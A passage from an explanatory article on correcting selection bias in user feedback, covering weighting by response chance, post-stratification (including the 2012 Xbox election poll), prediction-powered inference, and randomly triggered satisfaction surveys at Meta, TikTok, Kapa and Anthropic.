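The log provides everything except the last term. To estimate that term, Schnabel and colleagues set aside about 2,700 ratings, 5% of those that users had given to randomly chosen songs. They used the resulting weights to train a recommender on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves. Its mean squared error on the remaining ratings of randomly chosen songs was 0.989, compared with 1.891 for a recommender trained without weights.

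They also collected ratings from 290 people who browsed an online shop for a coat. This time they estimated the weights without any random ratings, using details such as the shopper's age and whether the shop promoted the coat. The error fell by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093, compared with 48% for the songs, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the random ratings.

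The weights don't have to be exact to help. In their film simulation, Schnabel and colleagues shrank the random sample used to estimate the weights, and even poor estimates gave better predictions than no weights. But even a small random sample tends to show the direction of the skew, while a company with only its own log may get that direction wrong.

### Adjusting to known population shares

Post-stratification avoids guessing response rates. It divides the population into groups, called cells, estimates opinion within each cell, and averages the results according to each cell's share of the population:

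estimate = sum of (people in cell × estimated opinion in cell) / total population

In the recipe example, weighting the preferences of frequent and occasional users by each group's true share gives the correct 45%, regardless of which group supplied most of the ratings. This works if the people who responded in each group are typical of that group.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts the method to annotators by copying the ratings of underrepresented groups. If a group makes up 30% of the population but 10% of the annotators, each of its ratings counts three times. The copies add no new opinions, so a few unusual members of a small group can also gain influence. The developer also has to know which group each annotator belongs to. Public preference datasets rarely record this in detail, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted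 RLHF* (2026), which used PRISM because it does. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting this information so that later researchers can apply these weights.

### The Xbox election poll

The best-known success of this approach is a poll run on the Xbox games console in the 45 days before the 2012 American presidential election. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people who had chosen to take part. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. Before correction, the answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

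When they first took part, people gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. Combining all the categories produces 176,256 cells. Half of them are for women, but the sample had only about 24,000 women, so most of those cells were empty. Wang and colleagues therefore used multilevel regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to voting across the whole sample. Its estimate for older Democratic women in Ohio, for example, draws on data from all the women, older people, Democrats and Ohioans in the sample. Where a category has few people, the model pulls that category's estimate towards the average. Wang and colleagues then weighted each cell by its share of voters in the 2008 exit polls, which covered 101,638 people.

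On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 points from the result. The average error across the states was 2.5 points. Even for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use a games console, the estimate was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. Wang and colleagues already knew the result when they published their analysis, but they took the population shares from 2008 so that a forecaster could have used the same method before the election.

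The poll had two advantages that chatbot feedback usually lacks. First, it recorded characteristics closely related to the answer. A person's party and last vote predict their next vote well, so people within a cell were fairly alike. Party also mattered for trends. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) later found that much of the apparent movement in opinion during the campaign came from changes in how readily Democrats and Republicans answered the poll.

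Second, the exit polls showed how common each kind of voter was, and the election provided a check on the result. No comparable count exists of people who like chatty answers. A company could weight by age and education, but in Prolific's data such traits explained very little of how individuals judged models, and the Indian telephone survey of vaccination was far off even after it was weighted to match the census.

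A closer equivalent of the 2008 vote would be a user's choice between a fixed pair of answers, one chatty and one plain. To use it, the company would need to know how the whole target population would choose, which again requires surveying people who did not volunteer.

### Chatbot ratings with assumed response rates

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested whether general knowledge about feedback buttons could replace such a survey. They started with 20,000 answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then sorted the prompts into topics and simulated users' ratings, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond.

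Morandi and Viswanathan's method estimates quality within each topic and weights each estimate by how often the topic occurs. Dividing the data by topic is not enough, because each topic still has two equations and three unknowns, as region 1 did. They therefore assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, and they expressed both assumptions as ranges. The table shows how far three estimates were from the true share of good answers, in percentage points. The first column gives the highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied response rates that the simulation allowed in any topic.

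| Highest ratio | Raw average | Weighted by topic only | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10:1 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30:1 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the raw average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the lower figure appears to be a mistake, since the detailed results start at 2.5. The corrected estimate was off by 4 to 13 points. At a ratio of 10:1, four models that were more elaborate but lacked the assumptions were off by 22 to 33 points. One of them produced a narrow uncertainty range that excluded the true value in all 50 simulated runs.

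When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally, the correction made the estimate worse because it adjusted for a bias that didn't exist. The other results depended partly on accurate assumptions. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates from a range centred on 7%, the figure the method assumed, and at 10:1 the typical ratio was about 3.2, close to the assumed 2.5. Nearly half of the answers were also excluded because their prompts didn't fit any topic.

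Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set the assumptions from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But those counts depend on both how often users respond and how satisfied they are, so the company must first guess at satisfaction, and they propose 50%. For region 1, where 0.08% of users click thumbs-up and 0.06% thumbs-down, that guess gives click rates of 0.16% for satisfied users and 0.12% for dissatisfied ones. Dividing by those rates just gives back the 50% satisfaction that the company assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that their ranges are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, but that width makes the estimate imprecise. At 10:1, its 95% range ran from 38% to 72%.

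They also cite a deployed system whose ratings showed 34% quality when its "recovered" true quality was 83%. If both figures are right, dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The source is *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a disclosure that Gupta and Morandi (2025) published to put their invention on record. It is a company's account of its own product, and the word "recovered" suggests that the 83% came from a correction of this kind, so the figures are weak evidence that such corrections work.

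### Asking a random sample

A company can replace the assumptions with data by asking randomly chosen users for a rating. Suppose it surveys region 1 this way, everyone replies, and 80% are satisfied. Only 57% of clicks there were positive, so dissatisfied users must be three times as likely to click as satisfied ones. Applying that ratio to region 2, where 33% of clicks were positive, gives the correct figure of 60% satisfied without a second survey. This works because each group clicks at the same rate in both regions, which the company could check with a few more random requests.

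Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample to correct a cheap but unreliable measure, such as a language model's judgement of every conversation. In its simplest form,

corrected average = average prediction for all conversations + average of (user's rating − prediction) in the random sample

Suppose a model judges 75% of all conversations satisfactory. In a random sample of 500, it judges 74% satisfactory, but only 62% of the users say they were satisfied. The model's figure for the sample is 12 points too high, so the corrected figure for all conversations is 63%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* explains that the corrected figure is unbiased even when the model's judgements are biased, and that good judgements make it more precise. If the judgements have a correlation of 0.7 with users' ratings, the best version of the method gets about as much precision from 500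 ratings as 980 would give without the model. At a correlation of 0.3, the equivalent is only about 550.

The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also lets a developer give poor predictions less weight, so they need not make the estimate less precise than one based on the ratings alone.

The sample has to be random both in whom the company asks and in who answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) tested the method on house prices with samples that were not random. When expensive houses were 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample, every version of the method gave biased results. A satisfaction survey answered mostly by happy users would have the same problem.

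### Random requests in deployed products

To improve Facebook's video recommendations, Meta picks viewing sessions at random each day and asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests, according to its paper *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). It weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, then trains a small model to predict how other viewers would have answered. Viewers agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules and 63.2% of those identified by the new model. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.8%. Meta still lists bias in how it samples and delivers the surveys as a problem to solve.

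TikTok also puts surveys in its video feed, and many people scroll past them. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict each user's chance of answering, based largely on how many earlier surveys they had answered, and weighted the answers by the inverse of that chance. They then tested how well models could tell a video that a user disliked from one that a user did not, using the quarter of responses from people least likely to answer. The model trained on the unweighted answers ranked the pair correctly 71% of the time, and the model trained on the weighted answers did so 86% of the time. In live tests, the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%.

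Everyone in that comparison had answered a survey, so it provides little evidence about people who never do. The weights also use TikTok's data on the user and the video, so they cannot account for someone who skips the survey because of what they thought of the video. Yu and colleagues add that some people may answer at random.

Some AI assistants ask for ratings in a similar way, including one that Kapa sells for answering questions on companies' websites. According to Kapa's *User satisfaction*, each question has a 4% chance of triggering a survey, after which the user gets no more surveys for 30 days. Someone who asks one question in a month has a 4% chance of receiving the survey, while someone who asks 50 has an 87% chance, so the survey overrepresents heavy users. But here the company set the 4% chance itself, so it can calculate each user's chance of receiving the survey. To represent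 all users equally, it could count the first person's answer 25 times and the second person's 1.15 times. It would still have to deal with users who ignore the survey.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, sometimes asks users how a session is going, and they can change how often the question appears. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that this prompt records only the rating, not the conversation, and that the company cannot use the responses to train its models. Such a survey can show whether satisfaction is rising, but training a reward model requires ratings that are matched to specific answers.

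The video companies therefore provide the best evidence that random requests for feedback can improve a deployed system. A chatbot company would need more of these requests to correct a reward model than to correct an average, because the chance that a user gives feedback can differ between jokes, refusals and farewells, and the company would have to estimate each chance separately.

### Which kinds of skew each method can reach

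The three methods address different parts of the problem.

| Source of skew | Weighting by response chance | Post-stratification | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the system | No, since non-users cannot respond | Only if users resemble non-users in the same cell | Only with recruitment outside the product |
| Who responds | Yes, if the chances are known | Only differences linked to recorded traits | Yes, except for people who decline |
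| Who asks which questions | Only where each group has judged such prompts | Only where each group has judged such prompts | Only if the company also assigns the prompts |
| Which answers people see | Answers shown rarely, but not those never shown | No | Only if the company also varies the answers |
| When people respond | Yes, if the chance is known for each turn | Only if the log records the turn | Yes, if the company picks the turn at random |

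Random requests for feedback are especially useful for correcting skew caused by when users give it. If Meta's chatbot had asked users to rate randomly chosen answers, farewells would have received ratings in proportion to how often they occurred, and a clarifying question about train times would have been as likely to be rated as the timetable that followed.

Unequal display is also fairly easy to correct when the company controls it. Comparison sites may use earlier votes to choose which models to show next, which breaks the assumptions of most prediction-powered methods. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends these methods to this case. But weighting cannot recover a preference for an answer that nobody saw, such as the religious reply in the bereavement example. Random requests for feedback also cannot show how parents would judge a cardiologist's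 question unless the company assigns that question to parents.
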